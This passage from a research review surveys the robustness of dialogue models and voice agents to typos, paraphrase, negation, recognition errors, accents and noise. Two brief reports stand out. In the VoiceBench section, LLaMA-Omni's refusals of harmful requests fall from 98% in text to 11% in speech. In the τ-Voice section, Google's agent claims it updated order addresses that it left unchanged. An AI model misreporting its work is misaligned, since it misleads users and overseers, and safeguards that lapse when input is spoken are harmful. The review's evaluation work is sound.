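Niu and Bansal's other task gives clearer evidence of over-stability, because success doesn't depend on comparing replies. Two bots each have a private list of friends, with details such as school and employer, and have to find the one friend on both lists. On each turn a bot can send a message or select a friend. The other bot sees the selection, and a wrong guess doesn't end the game.

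None of the edits that had worked on the Ubuntu models hurt DynoNet, the model that played both bots, so Niu and Bansal tried more drastic edits.

| Messages between the bots | Tasks completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94% | 16.06 |
| All words random | 82% | 22.87 |
| Random words, but entities kept | 95% | 17.19 |
| Misleading entities | 77% | 24.11 |

The bots still succeeded 82% of the time with meaningless messages, because they could learn from each other's selections. With only the names of schools, employers and so on left intact, they did as well as with normal messages. Niu and Bansal concluded that the bots used nothing else in the messages. That seems right for this task, where using only the names works because they carry nearly all the information. A model that used only the entity in "turn off the kitchen light" couldn't tell whether to turn the light off or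 on. The experiment shows that a high completion rate doesn't prove that a model uses the whole sentence, but not that a model trained on household commands would ignore "off".

Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, found similar indifference in several other models. They shuffled or removed parts of the conversation and measured the change in perplexity, which indicates how poorly a model predicts the human reply:

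$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)\right)$$

The $y_i$ are the $m$ words of the reply, and $x$ is the conversation so far. A perplexity of 29 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 29 equally likely words each time. On a set of everyday conversations, a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) had a perplexity of 28.73. Shuffling the words within every earlier message raised the perplexity by only 0.15. In one example, shuffling turned a shop assistant's greeting into "I afternoon help you Good?! Can", and a recurrent model still replied "How much is it?"

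There were exceptions. In simulated restaurant bookings, shuffling the messages raised the recurrent models' perplexity from near 1 to more than 40. On the mutual-friends task that Niu and Bansal used, removing all but the last message roughly tripled the transformer's perplexity. Dropping all the nouns on that task did more damage than dropping all the verbs, which fits DynoNet's reliance on entities.

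Perplexity is an average over every word in the reply, and many of those words are easy to guess whatever came before. A model could therefore get the one important word wrong without changing the average much. Even so, *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) supports the same conclusion. It found an average difference of less than 2 points between models trained on ordered and on shuffled conversations. *Learning from Perturbations* (2021) responded to Sankar's results with a training method meant to make models rely more on the history. All of these results come from small networks (Sankar's transformer had two layers), so they are poor evidence about the language models in Alexa+ or Gemini.

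The more general lesson that stable output can be a sign of a crude system does carry over. *GLARE* (2026) compares a language model with hand-written keyword patterns for turning questions into database queries. The patterns still work well when only the wording around the keywords changes, which the paper calls "merely deafness to syntax". When users misspell words, the patterns' match rate is 48.7%, compared with 79.6% for the language model.

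### Training on the edited text

If a model fails on edited conversations, an obvious remedy is to include some in its training. For the edits that preserve meaning, Niu and Bansal simply paired the edited conversation with the original human reply and continued training. The edits that change the meaning need the opposite treatment, because the model has to learn that the old reply no longer fits. Written as a quantity to minimise, the training objective is

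$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid s_i) + \alpha\sum_i \max\big(0,\; M + \log P(t_i \mid a_i) - \log P(t_i \mid s_i)\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the original conversation, $a_i$ the edited one and $t_i$ the human reply. The first term rewards the model for giving the human reply a high probability after the original conversation. The second is called a max-margin loss. It penalises the model unless the reply is more probable after the original conversation than after the edited one, by at least the margin $M$ (0.1 on the logarithmic scale). The weight $\alpha$ was 1.

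After ordinary training, the models already gave the human reply a higher probability after the original conversation than after the altered one, so the second term added little to their training. Niu and Bansal therefore used the model's own replies in that term instead of the human ones. The difference in probability slightly weakens their claim that the models ignored negation, since it suggests that the "not" had some effect. However, the models may also just have memorised some of the training conversations.

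Training on edited text improved VHRED's scores even on unedited conversations. With all five meaning-preserving edits combined, activity F1 rose from 5.94 to 6.74 and entity F1 from 3.52 to 3.97. Training on negation had no significant effect on unedited conversations but, as intended, lowered activity F1 to 5.01 and entity F1 to 3.12 on negated ones. These lower scores show that the replies have less in common with the original human message, but don't show whether they suit the negated conversation. In the GRUB example, the retrained model replied to the negated suggestion with a sentence that said twice that it didn't know how to do that.

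Human judgments showed less improvement from retraining than the F1 scores did. Crowd workers compared 100 replies from each retrained version of VHRED with the original model's replies, one worker per pair. They preferred the version trained on all five meaning-preserving edits in 49 cases and the original in 28. But they preferred the original to the version trained on negation by 41 to 34, and to the one trained on database paraphrases by 41 to 37. Only the first of these differences is statistically significant in a sign test that excludes ties. The judges weren't Ubuntu experts, so they could tell whether a reply sounded sensible but usually not whether it would fix the problem.

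Einolghozati and colleagues found that adding automatically labelled paraphrases to the training data raised accuracy on the adversarial test set from 29.2% to 40.3% but lowered accuracy on ordinary requests from 87.1% to 86.4%. Also penalizing the model for treating a request and its paraphrase differently raised adversarial accuracy to 41.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.6%. If most people phrase their requests in ordinary ways, that loss would outweigh the gain. Training against one type of edit also helps with others, but less. The benefit was largest when the test paraphrases came from the same translation system and language as the training ones.

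### Misspellings in current models

Misspellings still appear to make language models less accurate. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misspelled a tenth of the words in questions from four benchmarks of reading, common sense and mathematics. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% when one letter in each of those words was replaced with one from a neighbouring key, and to 85.8% when two adjacent letters were swapped. The drop was larger in the model's more thorough reasoning mode, where neighbouring-key typos reduced accuracy from 90.5% to 75.8%.

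Language models split text into tokens, which are words or common pieces of words, and the proposed explanation is that a typo can break a familiar word into odd fragments. Niu and Bansal, however, had found that splitting words into pieces protected VHRED against grammar errors. A word with the wrong ending still has a recognisable stem, while "expkains" doesn't split into anything useful.

The evidence that typos reduce accuracy by fragmenting the text is mixed. In one controlled comparison on maths problems, a Llama model scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos and 66.2% with harmless padding of the same length. It scored 68.2% with transposed letters, even though they fragmented the text as much as the neighbouring-key typos did. A statistical analysis of many more examples supports the explanation better: fragmentation roughly doubled the odds that a correct answer became wrong.

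Zhu and colleagues report that fillers like "um" and "you know" hardly affected smaller open models. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored 84.5% on clean maths problems, 84.0% with fillers and 56.9% with transposed letters. The filler result is more useful for voice assistants because fillers are common in speech, while a recogniser seldom produces a string like "expkains". A recogniser is more likely to substitute another real word, which leaves the tokens intact but may change the meaning. Niu and Bansal's edits also resemble typing errors more than recognition errors. They suggest that non-native speakers may swap words when talking, but none of their experiments imitates a misheard word.

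*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging word-level edit lowered Claude's average score by 6.5 percentage points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Deleting common words, an edit Niu and Bansal used in 2018, was still among the most damaging for Claude. But these figures exaggerate what a typical user would see. The typo setting gives every word a 50% chance of an error, and taking the worst of several edits means some of the drop is random variation. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning.

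Model size doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to robustness. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear relationship between the two among small models, a few of which did slightly better on noisy text. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small models on datasets that included 500 voice-assistant requests. Among the 28 reasonably accurate ones, swapping adjacent words lowered scores by 2.2 points on average. Typos lowered scores by 1.3 to 25.9 points in the models they single out, and the model that was most accurate on clean text lost 11.7. They made only one random set of edits, so the exact ranking may not hold up.

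Ganesh and colleagues also report that converting the requests to lower case had exactly zero effect on all 28 models. The requests were probably in lower case already. These small models made mistakes even on unedited requests, and for 21 of the 41 models the most common mistake was confusing a command to play music with a question about music.

### Paraphrase and negation in current models

Paraphrases now seem to do less damage than they did to VHRED. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and those of most open models by about a point or less, but it lowered GPT-5's by 5.7 points. The paraphrases were much better than in 2018, with about 98% of human ratings at 4 or 5 out of 5, so less of the measured effect comes from lost information. But a language model wrote them and may have made the questions tidier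 than the originals, which someone rephrasing a request while cooking is unlikely to do.

There is less evidence on edits that change the meaning. The best recent design comes from programming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) asked models to predict the output of short programs, then either changed the input or rewrote the program without altering what it does. Running the program gives the correct answer in both cases, so researchers don't have to guess how much a reply should change. Performance was generally a bit lower after the edits, and substantially lower for GPT-5.2. A recent model can therefore still be fragile in a task with exact answers, but predicting a program's output is very different from understanding a spoken request.

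*perturber* (2026), a tool for generating edited text, describes models as brittle to negation but gives no figure with the claim. Zhu, Romanou, Ganesh and their colleagues all used edits meant to preserve meaning, so their results don't show whether Niu and Bansal's finding still holds. A fairly simple smart-home version of the test would give an assistant matched commands, such as "turn off the kitchen light" and "don't turn off the kitchen light", and check the light instead of the wording of the reply.

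## Experiments with speech recognition errors and imperfect speech

Most edits in text experiments imitate typing errors. Speech differs from benchmark text in other ways, some of which are present before a recogniser makes any mistakes. *How Robust r u?* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares a typed hotel search with a spoken one. In the typed version, the user writes "I need a hotel in Fisherman's Wharf" and gives the price range when the agent asks for it. In the spoken version, the user says both at once, with an "ummm", an "uhhh" and a change of wording halfway through, and the recogniser then turns "price range" into "pressure engine".

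### How speech differs from benchmark text

The last column of this table assumes a cascaded system. In a speech-to-speech model, a single network has to handle nearly all of these difficulties.

| Difference | Example | What it disturbs |
|---|---|---|
| No punctuation | "Don't! Stop the music" becomes "don't stop the music" | The language model, which reads the opposite request |
| Hesitation | "Turn off the, um... kitchen light" | The software that decides when a request is over |
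| Restart or self-correction | "Set a timer for fifty, sorry, fifteen minutes" | The language model, which has to discard the first number |
| Details spread over several turns | A number plate given two or three characters at a time | The part that keeps track of the conversation |
| Accent | "Living room" with the vowel of "leaving" | The recogniser |
| Atypical speech | "What is the ca-ca-capital of France?" | The recogniser |
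| Distance from the microphone | A request from the far end of the room, which loses its high frequencies | The wake-word detector and the recogniser |
| Room echo | In a tiled kitchen, the end of one word overlaps the start of the next | The recogniser |
| Competing voices | Someone on television says "fifty" just after the user says "fifteen" | The recogniser, and any step that works out who is speaking |
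| Clipped audio | A shout close to the device overloads the microphone and flattens the peaks of the sound | The recogniser |
| Cut-off audio | "Delete all" arrives as "delete" | The recogniser, which may also guess at the missing words |

*Voice Agents Under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) groups such problems by what the assistant gets wrong: the words, who said them, or whether the speaker has finished. Word error rate mainly measures the first. Even when the recogniser transcribes every word correctly, the assistant can still mistake speech from a television for a user's command.

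### Simulated and real recognition errors

The language model in a cascaded system receives only a transcript, so researchers can test it on text alone. They can have a program insert plausible recognition errors into clean text or, with more effort, record people and run a recogniser on the recordings. Gopalakrishnan, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2020) did both at Amazon in *Are Neural Open-Domain Dialog Systems Robust to Speech Recognition Errors*, using the same chatbot and conversations from the same collection.

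The chatbot was TransferTransfo, which is built on an early GPT model. The conversations were typed chats between crowd workers on general topics. The model had to write the next reply and, in a separate task, pick the real next reply out of five. The other four came from unrelated conversations, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In these tests the model received only the last thing the user had said.

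Gopalakrishnan and colleagues simulated errors with a program that replaced short sequences of words with ones a recogniser had mistaken them for in an internal Amazon user study. They set the program to reach a word error rate of 10%, 15%, 20% or 30%. For the real errors, people read 80 of the typed conversations aloud on their own equipment, and an Amazon recogniser transcribed the recordings. Its word error rate ranged from 10% to 39% across conversations.

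The table shows how often the model picked the right reply on two test sets, one with common topics and one with rare ones.

| What the model read | Common topics | Rare topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 73.7% | 77.7% |
| Correct words, no punctuation | 69.7% | 74.8% |
| Simulated errors, 10% WER | 66.6% | 71.5% |
| Simulated errors, 15% WER | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| Simulated errors, 20% WER | 63.8% | 68.4% |
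| Simulated errors, 30% WER | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Original text of the conversations read aloud | 76.3% | 78.6% |
| Recogniser's transcripts of those conversations | 65.6% | 69.4% |

Missing punctuation, rather than wrong words, probably explains about four of the nearly 14 points lost in the fall from 73.7% to 60.0%. Between 10% and 30% WER, accuracy on common topics drops by about 3.3 points for every 10 points of WER. Extending that line back to zero errors gives 69.9%, almost exactly the score for correct text without punctuation. The same calculation works for rare topics. Many current recognisers insert punctuation, so this part of the loss should be smaller today.

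Real errors lowered performance by 10.7 points on common topics and 9.2 on rare ones, close to the loss from simulated errors at 20% WER. But the simulator was much less accurate at reproducing the specific errors. Only about 10% of the substitutions in the real transcripts also appeared in the simulated ones, which had more inserted and deleted words. One speaker's "$110 million" was transcribed as "hungry and 10 medium", an error unlikely to appear in a table of common confusions, and the chatbot replied by wondering whether "she can eat the food".

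This difference mattered when Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained the chatbot on simulated errors to fix the problem. With simulated errors at 30% WER in both training and testing, accuracy on common topics rose from 60.0% to 64.2%. On real transcripts, the same training raised it only from 65.6% to 66.1%, and the best of the four error rates gave 67.2%. On rare topics, a model trained on correct text without punctuation did as well as any trained on simulated errors. Training on simulated errors therefore did very little to prepare the model for real ones, beyond getting it used to missing punctuation.

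Simulated noise can give a rough estimate of how sensitive a model is to recognition errors if the error rate is realistic, but it is a poor guide to which requests will fail. A model could pass a test with thousands of simulated errors and still fail on a confusion that a particular recogniser makes every day.

The evidence on written replies is weaker. On common topics with real errors, their word overlap with the human reply fell only from 15.5% to 14.5%, but as with the Ubuntu scores, good replies can score low on this measure if they are worded differently. Human raters gave the replies between 3.1 and 3.7 out of 5 for appropriateness, with no clear difference between the original model and the retrained ones. They rated only replies to transcripts with errors, so their scores don't show how much harm the errors did. The speakers were also reading typed sentences, so even the "real"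 condition lacked most of the hesitations and restarts of ordinary talk.

### Spoken conversations about hotels and trains

Kim and colleagues, also at Amazon, avoided this last problem by recording unscripted speech. They paired participants for 107 conversations about visiting San Francisco, with one person as the tourist and the other as an agent who could search a database. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 24.09% on the tourists' speech.

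They then tested TripPy, the model that mostly copies details from the conversation, after training it on typed conversations about Cambridge. It got every detail of the user's request right in 54.3% of turns in typed test conversations, but in only 0.4% of turns, or about four out of 936, in spoken ones. This measure is strict, because one wrong detail makes the whole turn wrong. But TripPy's $F_1$ score for individual details, which gives partial credit, also fell from 90.8% to 43.2%.

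Kim and colleagues also gave TripPy hand-typed transcripts of the tourists' speech, which removed every recognition error. The score rose only to 48.6%, recovering about a ninth of the loss. The rest came from the way people talk and from the move to another city with different hotels and place names, and the experiment can't separate the two. Recognition errors did more damage in another task, which was to detect questions whose answers have to be looked up, such as the price of parking.

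Giving TripPy the recogniser's second and third transcripts as well as its first made little difference, partly because the correct words were often missing from all of them. Even picking the best of ten transcripts every time would have reduced the word error rate only to 21.89%.

*SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023) has far more speech, with 5,700 recorded phone calls in which one person helped another book trains, hotels and restaurants. The best model for tracking requests got every detail right in 25.65% of turns, and the best complete system fulfilled the caller's request in 52.1% of conversations. The calls have no typed counterparts, so these scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from speech.

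The calls contain problems that word-level edits to text would never produce. One caller gives a 16-digit ID number in four pieces. The recogniser drops the 8 from the first piece, and when the caller corrects the third piece, the recogniser writes "7 5 to 4" for 7524. The system has to work out which four digits to replace. Another caller asks to book for "me, my parents and my grandparents", which the system has to count as five people. A perfect transcript would help with the first request but not the second.

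### Speakers, rooms and microphones

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) is the best-known evidence that recognisers handle some groups of speakers worse than others. It tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so the errors came from the sound of the speech and not only from its vocabulary or grammar. All five companies have since replaced their models, so the exact figures are out of date.

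Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more recent numbers in *Back to Basics*, using a benchmark called WildASR. They tested seven recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. All the speech is recorded, but a program added the room and microphone effects, so each effect has a matched comparison. The table gives the average word error rate in English.

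| Condition | People reading aloud | People in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Room echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Distance from the microphone | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Mobile phone compression | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7% | 87.6% |

In the first row, the error rate is almost 16 points higher for conversation than for reading aloud. This is a larger increase than any of the added effects causes, except the bursts of noise. The two columns use different datasets, so differences in recording quality and transcription habits may account for some of the gap. Still, anyone who tests a recogniser only on people reading aloud would miss a large part of the problem, however much echo they add.

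The 87.6% for bursts of noise needs more caution because inserted words count as errors. A recogniser that invents text can have an error rate above 100%, and one or two such systems can raise the average of all seven. In Chinese conversations, the same bursts added only about 10 points. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives an example from these recordings, in which a different recogniser turned "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" into "things about her that look like a". A language model might try to answer this sentence, even though a listener would notice at once that it is broken.

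Some of the test conditions are also harsher than those in most homes. Tay and colleagues placed the simulated speaker 4, 8 or 16 metres from the microphone, and 16 metres is longer than nearly any living room. Their strongest echo takes 1.6 seconds to die away, which is more typical of a large hall than a furnished room. But the benchmark doesn't include people talking over each other, which is common in homes.

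When Tay and colleagues gradually increased the echo for one model, Qwen2-Audio, its overall error rate rose slowly, but the error rate on the recordings it handled worst rose much faster. In a room with that kind of echo, most requests would still work, but a minority would become unusable.

Ivry and colleagues cite a test by Laskar and colleagues, who turned written requests into synthesised speech, added noise, and checked whether models still called the right software tools. Performance changed only modestly with the amount of noise.

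Among groups of speakers, children had by far the highest error rates in English.

| Speakers | Lowest WER of the seven recognisers | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults (50 and over) | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Non-native accents | 2.2% | 6.8% |
| Children | 18.2% | 29.4% |

The low error rates for accented English are encouraging, but the test didn't compare Black and white Americans, so it can't show whether the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found has closed. The low rates also didn't carry over to regional accents of Mandarin, on which six of the seven recognisers had error rates of 38% or more. The seventh, Qwen2-Audio, had a rate of 7.5%, although it did worst on accented English.

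Recognisers built on language models can also be over-sensitive to how their prompts are worded. Tay and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to transcribe the same recordings with ten different prompts. The wording hardly mattered in English, but for Chinese children's speech the error rate had a standard deviation of 46 points across the ten prompts. Users wouldn't see this variation directly, because a product's designers choose the prompt, but a benchmark that tries only one wording could misjudge the model badly.

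### Synthesised voices are easier to understand

Recording hundreds of children or people with a particular accent is expensive, so many tests use a speech synthesiser instead. Tay and colleagues tested the effect of this by having a synthesiser read the children's sentences in childlike voices. Whisper got 3.7% of the words wrong with the synthesised speech, compared with 21.7% with the actual children. The synthesiser imitated the pitch of a child's voice but not the hesitations and unsteady pronunciation.

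The children's speech wasn't simply unintelligible. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on samples from across the benchmark, though Tay and colleagues don't give a separate figure for children.

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) found the same bias in a test of answers instead of transcripts. The benchmark combines recorded and synthesised questions and scores the system's replies. One set of questions came in both versions, and all six systems did better with the synthesised voice, but by very different amounts. On a scale of 1 to 5, a cascaded system made of Whisper and a small Llama model scored 4.04 with recorded speech and 4.22 with synthesised speech, while a speech model called VITA scored 2.15 and 3.21. Testing only with synthetic speech would have made VITA seem far more usable than it was.

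The results for accents were similar. Systems did worse with speakers from India and the Philippines than with those from the United States, Britain or Australia, and the difference was larger in recordings than in synthesised accents. Synthesisers probably produce a milder accent than many real speakers have.

Chen and colleagues also gave each system the same questions as text. The cascaded system scored 80.3 out of 100 overall with text and 74.5 with speech, largely because of the recogniser's mistakes. VITA fell from 75.1 with text to 39.3 with speech. LLaMA-Omni, a speech model based on the same Llama model as the cascaded system, refused 98% of harmful requests in text but only 11% when a synthesised voice spoke them. The scoring program looked for stock refusal phrases, so it may have missed some refusals, but the cascaded system showed no such drop under the same scoring.

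### Very short requests and unfinished ones

People often say only a word or two to a voice assistant. In Tay and colleagues' recordings of fewer than six words, the seven recognisers had word error rates between 38.7% and 73.9% in English. Word error rate can overstate the problem in such short recordings, because one wrong word in "stop music" gives a rate of 50%. The share of transcripts with serious changes or additions to the meaning is a better guide, and it ranged from 20.5% to 38.5%.

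That is still a lot. Part of the reason may be that such a short clip contains little sound, so a recogniser relies more on which words are probable. The clips came from YouTube, where "stop" might be part of any conversation. A smart speaker's recogniser can treat a command as likely and may do much better, but none of these tests measured that.

Recordings that break off in the middle were easier. Tay and colleagues cut sentences short by hand and compared each transcript with the words that remained. Between 6.1% and 12.4% of the English transcripts had serious errors of meaning. Some of these errors occurred because the recogniser completed the sentence. This is a particular risk for an assistant that can act, because it may carry out a command the speaker never finished, whereas a person who heard only "delete" would normally wait or ask.

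### Hesitations, corrections and repeated sounds

Misspellings hurt text models much more than "um" and "you know" did. Chen and colleagues also found that fillers did little harm to their cascaded system. They used GPT-4o to add typical speech errors to clean questions and a synthesiser to read them aloud. Adding an "uh" lowered the cascaded system's score from 4.68 to 4.65, while Qwen2-Audio, which here answered questions directly from the sound, fell from 3.89 to 3.36. A correction such as "the nocebo I mean, the placebo phenomenon" lowered the cascaded system's score to 4.55 and LLaMA-Omni's from 3.95 to 3.24.

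Mispronunciation lowered scores the most, bringing the cascaded system down to 4.00. But the example Chen and colleagues give, "phenomemon", is a misspelling that a synthesiser read aloud. People do make slips like that, but the test provides little evidence of how a system would handle someone who pronounces the whole sentence differently.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *VocalBench-DF*, used synthesised speech to test 22 speech models on a wider range of difficulties. They used 2,300 factual questions and measured the share of its normal accuracy that each model kept. Whisper with GPT-4o, for example, kept 0.83 of its accuracy, which fell from 60.7% to about 50%.

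| Difficulty | Whisper with GPT-4o | GPT-4o-audio | Average of 22 speech models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated words or sounds | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Filler words | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Pauses | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Self-correction | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Restart after irrelevant talk | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Background music | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Other people talking | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
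| White noise | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Every model scored either below 0.30 or above 0.86 on restarts, so the average of 0.48 isn't representative of any of them. In this test, the speaker talks about something irrelevant for 28 to 54 seconds, says "Let's start over", and asks the question. An ordinary restart is much shorter, such as "Turn off the, no, can you dim the light". A model that fails the test may have trouble with long recordings but still cope well with a normal false start.

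GPT-4o-audio's score for white noise is just as odd. The model kept nearly all its accuracy with music or other voices in the background, but only a fifth of it with white noise. This could be a real weakness or a quirk of the test, which is worth repeating with a recorded fan or a running tap before drawing conclusions about how the model would perform in a kitchen.

The results for repetition matter most for people with speech impairments. Models kept 95% of their accuracy on average when the speaker repeated whole words ("capital capital"), but 72% when the speaker repeated the first sound of a word ("ca-ca-capital") and 65% when the repeated sound could be anywhere in the word. Repeating a sound creates fragments that can sound like other words.

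Liu and colleagues were motivated by people who have had a stroke or have Parkinson's disease, but they didn't record any. They list as limitations that they used synthetic speech and didn't imitate disorders of articulation, such as slurred consonants. The comparison with children's voices suggests that real impaired speech would be harder than synthetic impaired speech. But the test's repetitions are very frequent, so it may exaggerate the problem for someone who stutters only occasionally. Without recordings of people with impaired speech, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

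### People speaking without a script

Of these tests, *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to natural conversation. It uses 452 English conversations of three to eight turns, recorded with 47 people who had a goal but no script. The recordings keep pauses, accents, background noise and interruptions. Each test replays a conversation up to the last request and checks whether the model's answer meets every requirement on a list.

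Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 54.65% of conversations correct. GPT Realtime, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI, got 20.35% correct when it answered in speech and 23.45% when it answered in text. Each speaker deliberately tried to make either GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro fail, talking to the model until it made a mistake, and that mistake became the test. The results therefore don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, and the method puts those two models at a disadvantage compared with the others.

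Gosai and colleagues then used a synthesiser to read transcripts of 385 of the conversations aloud, to test how much of the difficulty came from the sound of the speech. Replacing the hesitant human voices with a smooth synthetic one made almost no difference for the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which went from 55.6% to 56.6%. GPT Realtime improved from 24.2% to 29.4% when it answered in text and declined slightly when it answered in speech.

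This result differs from the one for children's speech because Whisper only had to transcribe the children, while these models had to follow a conversation, and the synthetic version still contained most of what made the conversation hard to follow. If someone says "Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six" and the transcript includes both numbers, the synthesiser reads out both. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that giving TripPy correct transcripts repaired only a small part of the loss.

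Such corrections were the hardest category on average, with 18% of answers correct across all models. The exact figure is uncertain because the reported percentages are only possible with 117 of these conversations, but the paper's data summary lists 83. The summary may have swapped this count with the one for another category, which tested whether models contradict themselves.

The study also bears on whether a cascaded system or a speech-to-speech model copes better with imperfect speech. In 2024, Chen and colleagues' simple cascaded system beat every speech model by more than 10 points, and Liu and colleagues found that Whisper with GPT-4o lost less accuracy than most speech models did. Gosai and colleagues tested the same models both ways. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 55.6% when given the audio and 49.9% when given Whisper's transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, scored higher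 with a transcript (45.7%) than with audio (41.6%). The advantage of transcription therefore seems to depend on how well a model has learned to use sound, and the newer, stronger model used it better.

The difference was larger in the 67 conversations with interruptions or with sounds that mattered to the answer, such as heavy rain in the background before the speaker asks what to wear. On these conversations, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.3% from the audio and 34.3% from the transcript. GPT-5 answered 35.8% correctly from transcripts alone, perhaps because it could guess some of the missing information from the rest of the conversation.

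## Simulated conversations with voice agents under noise and interruption

Scoring a single reply to a recording leaves out what happens after a mistake, when the person repeats the request, corrects the assistant or gives up. Because a recording can't react, testing a whole conversation requires a person or a program to play the user. A program is cheaper and can repeat the same call many times with one thing changed. Researchers usually run these tests on voice agents. The term is broader than "voice assistant" and covers any system that listens, talks and carries out tasks with outside tools, such as an airline's booking database. Most of the tests imitate customer service calls, which differ in several ways from requests to a smart speaker at home.

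### Building a caller

For *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) built such a caller to test agents on shop returns, flight changes and phone plans. They work at Princeton University and at Sierra, which sells voice agents.

Each call begins with a script. In one, a caller named Mei Patel wants to swap a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct an address she may have mistyped, but she can't remember her email address. GPT-4.1, a language model, writes her turns one at a time. Its instructions are to include "um" and false starts, and to hold back details until the agent asks for them. A speech synthesiser then reads each turn aloud in the voice of one of seven characters.

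Next, a program plays street noise, chatter or television news behind the caller's voice, and about once a minute it adds a sudden noise such as a car horn or a barking dog. It muffles one utterance in five, as if the caller had moved away from the phone, and cuts out 150-millisecond fragments to imitate a bad connection. The caller also coughs, sneezes and says things like "hold on a second" to someone else.

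The simulation advances in steps of 200 milliseconds. In each step, the caller and the agent both send and receive that much audio, so they can talk at the same time. The caller waits for a second of silence before she replies. While the agent is talking, a language model decides every two seconds whether she should interrupt and whether she should say "mm-hmm" to show she is listening. The voice services measure time by the audio they have received, not by the clock, so the simulation can stop while GPT-4.1 writes a turn without causing a pause in the call.

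The agent can look up and change records in a mock database. When the call ends, a program compares the database with the correct version, and a language model checks whether the agent gave the caller the required information. The jigsaw call required four changes: the address on two orders, the address in Mei's profile, and the puzzle itself. Google's agent changed only the profile but said it had updated the orders' addresses too, so someone reading only its replies might have thought that all three addresses were correct.

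### Most of the loss comes before the noise

Ray and colleagues gave 278 tasks to three speech-to-speech services for developers: OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini Live 2.5 Flash and xAI's Grok Voice Agent. In the clean condition, callers had American accents, only telephone compression affected the sound, and nobody interrupted. The realistic condition added other accents, noise, dropouts and interruptions. The table gives the share of tasks each voice agent completed, first in the clean condition and then in the realistic one, and includes two text models for comparison.

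| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (114) | 81% | 76% | 71%, 45% | 45%, 30% | 48%, 39% |
| Airline (50) | 83% | 53% | 48%, 40% | 28%, 30% | 46%, 36% |
| Telecom (114) | 90% | 34% | 28%, 21% | 20%, 18% | 58%, 40% |
| Average of the three | 85% | 54% | 49%, 35% | 31%, 26% | 51%, 38% |

The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% of tasks in clean conditions and between 26% and 38% in realistic ones, while GPT-5 completed 85% in text. Most of that gap was already present in clean conditions. Google's agent was 54 points behind GPT-5 in the clean condition and lost only 5 more in the realistic one. For OpenAI's and xAI's agents, the clean condition accounted for about three-quarters of the gap. A tester who compared only a voice agent's clean and realistic scores would therefore miss most of its gap with text.

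The gap doesn't measure the effect of speech alone, though, because GPT-5 is a different model from the voice agents and can reason for as long as it needs to, while a voice agent has to answer within a second or two. GPT-4.1, which answers without a separate reasoning step, averaged only 54% in text, barely ahead of the best voice agent, and xAI's voice agent easily beat it in telecom. Ray and colleagues don't report a matched comparison, in which each voice agent would receive the same requests in writing.

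The retail results are the best evidence that speech itself lowers agents' performance. Reasoning made little difference there (81% with it, 76% without), yet Google's and xAI's agents completed fewer than half the tasks with clean audio. Retail calls depend heavily on names, email addresses and order numbers, which are hard to hear correctly.

### Noise, accents and interruptions one at a time

For the retail tasks, Ray and colleagues also added each group of difficulties separately.

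| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Noise and dropouts | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

On average, accents lowered the agents' scores by 10 points, interruptions and other turn-taking by 7, and noise by only 4. These effects varied widely between providers. Accents hardly affected Google's agent but lowered the score of xAI's by 18 points, while interruptions hurt Google's and OpenAI's agents but not xAI's.

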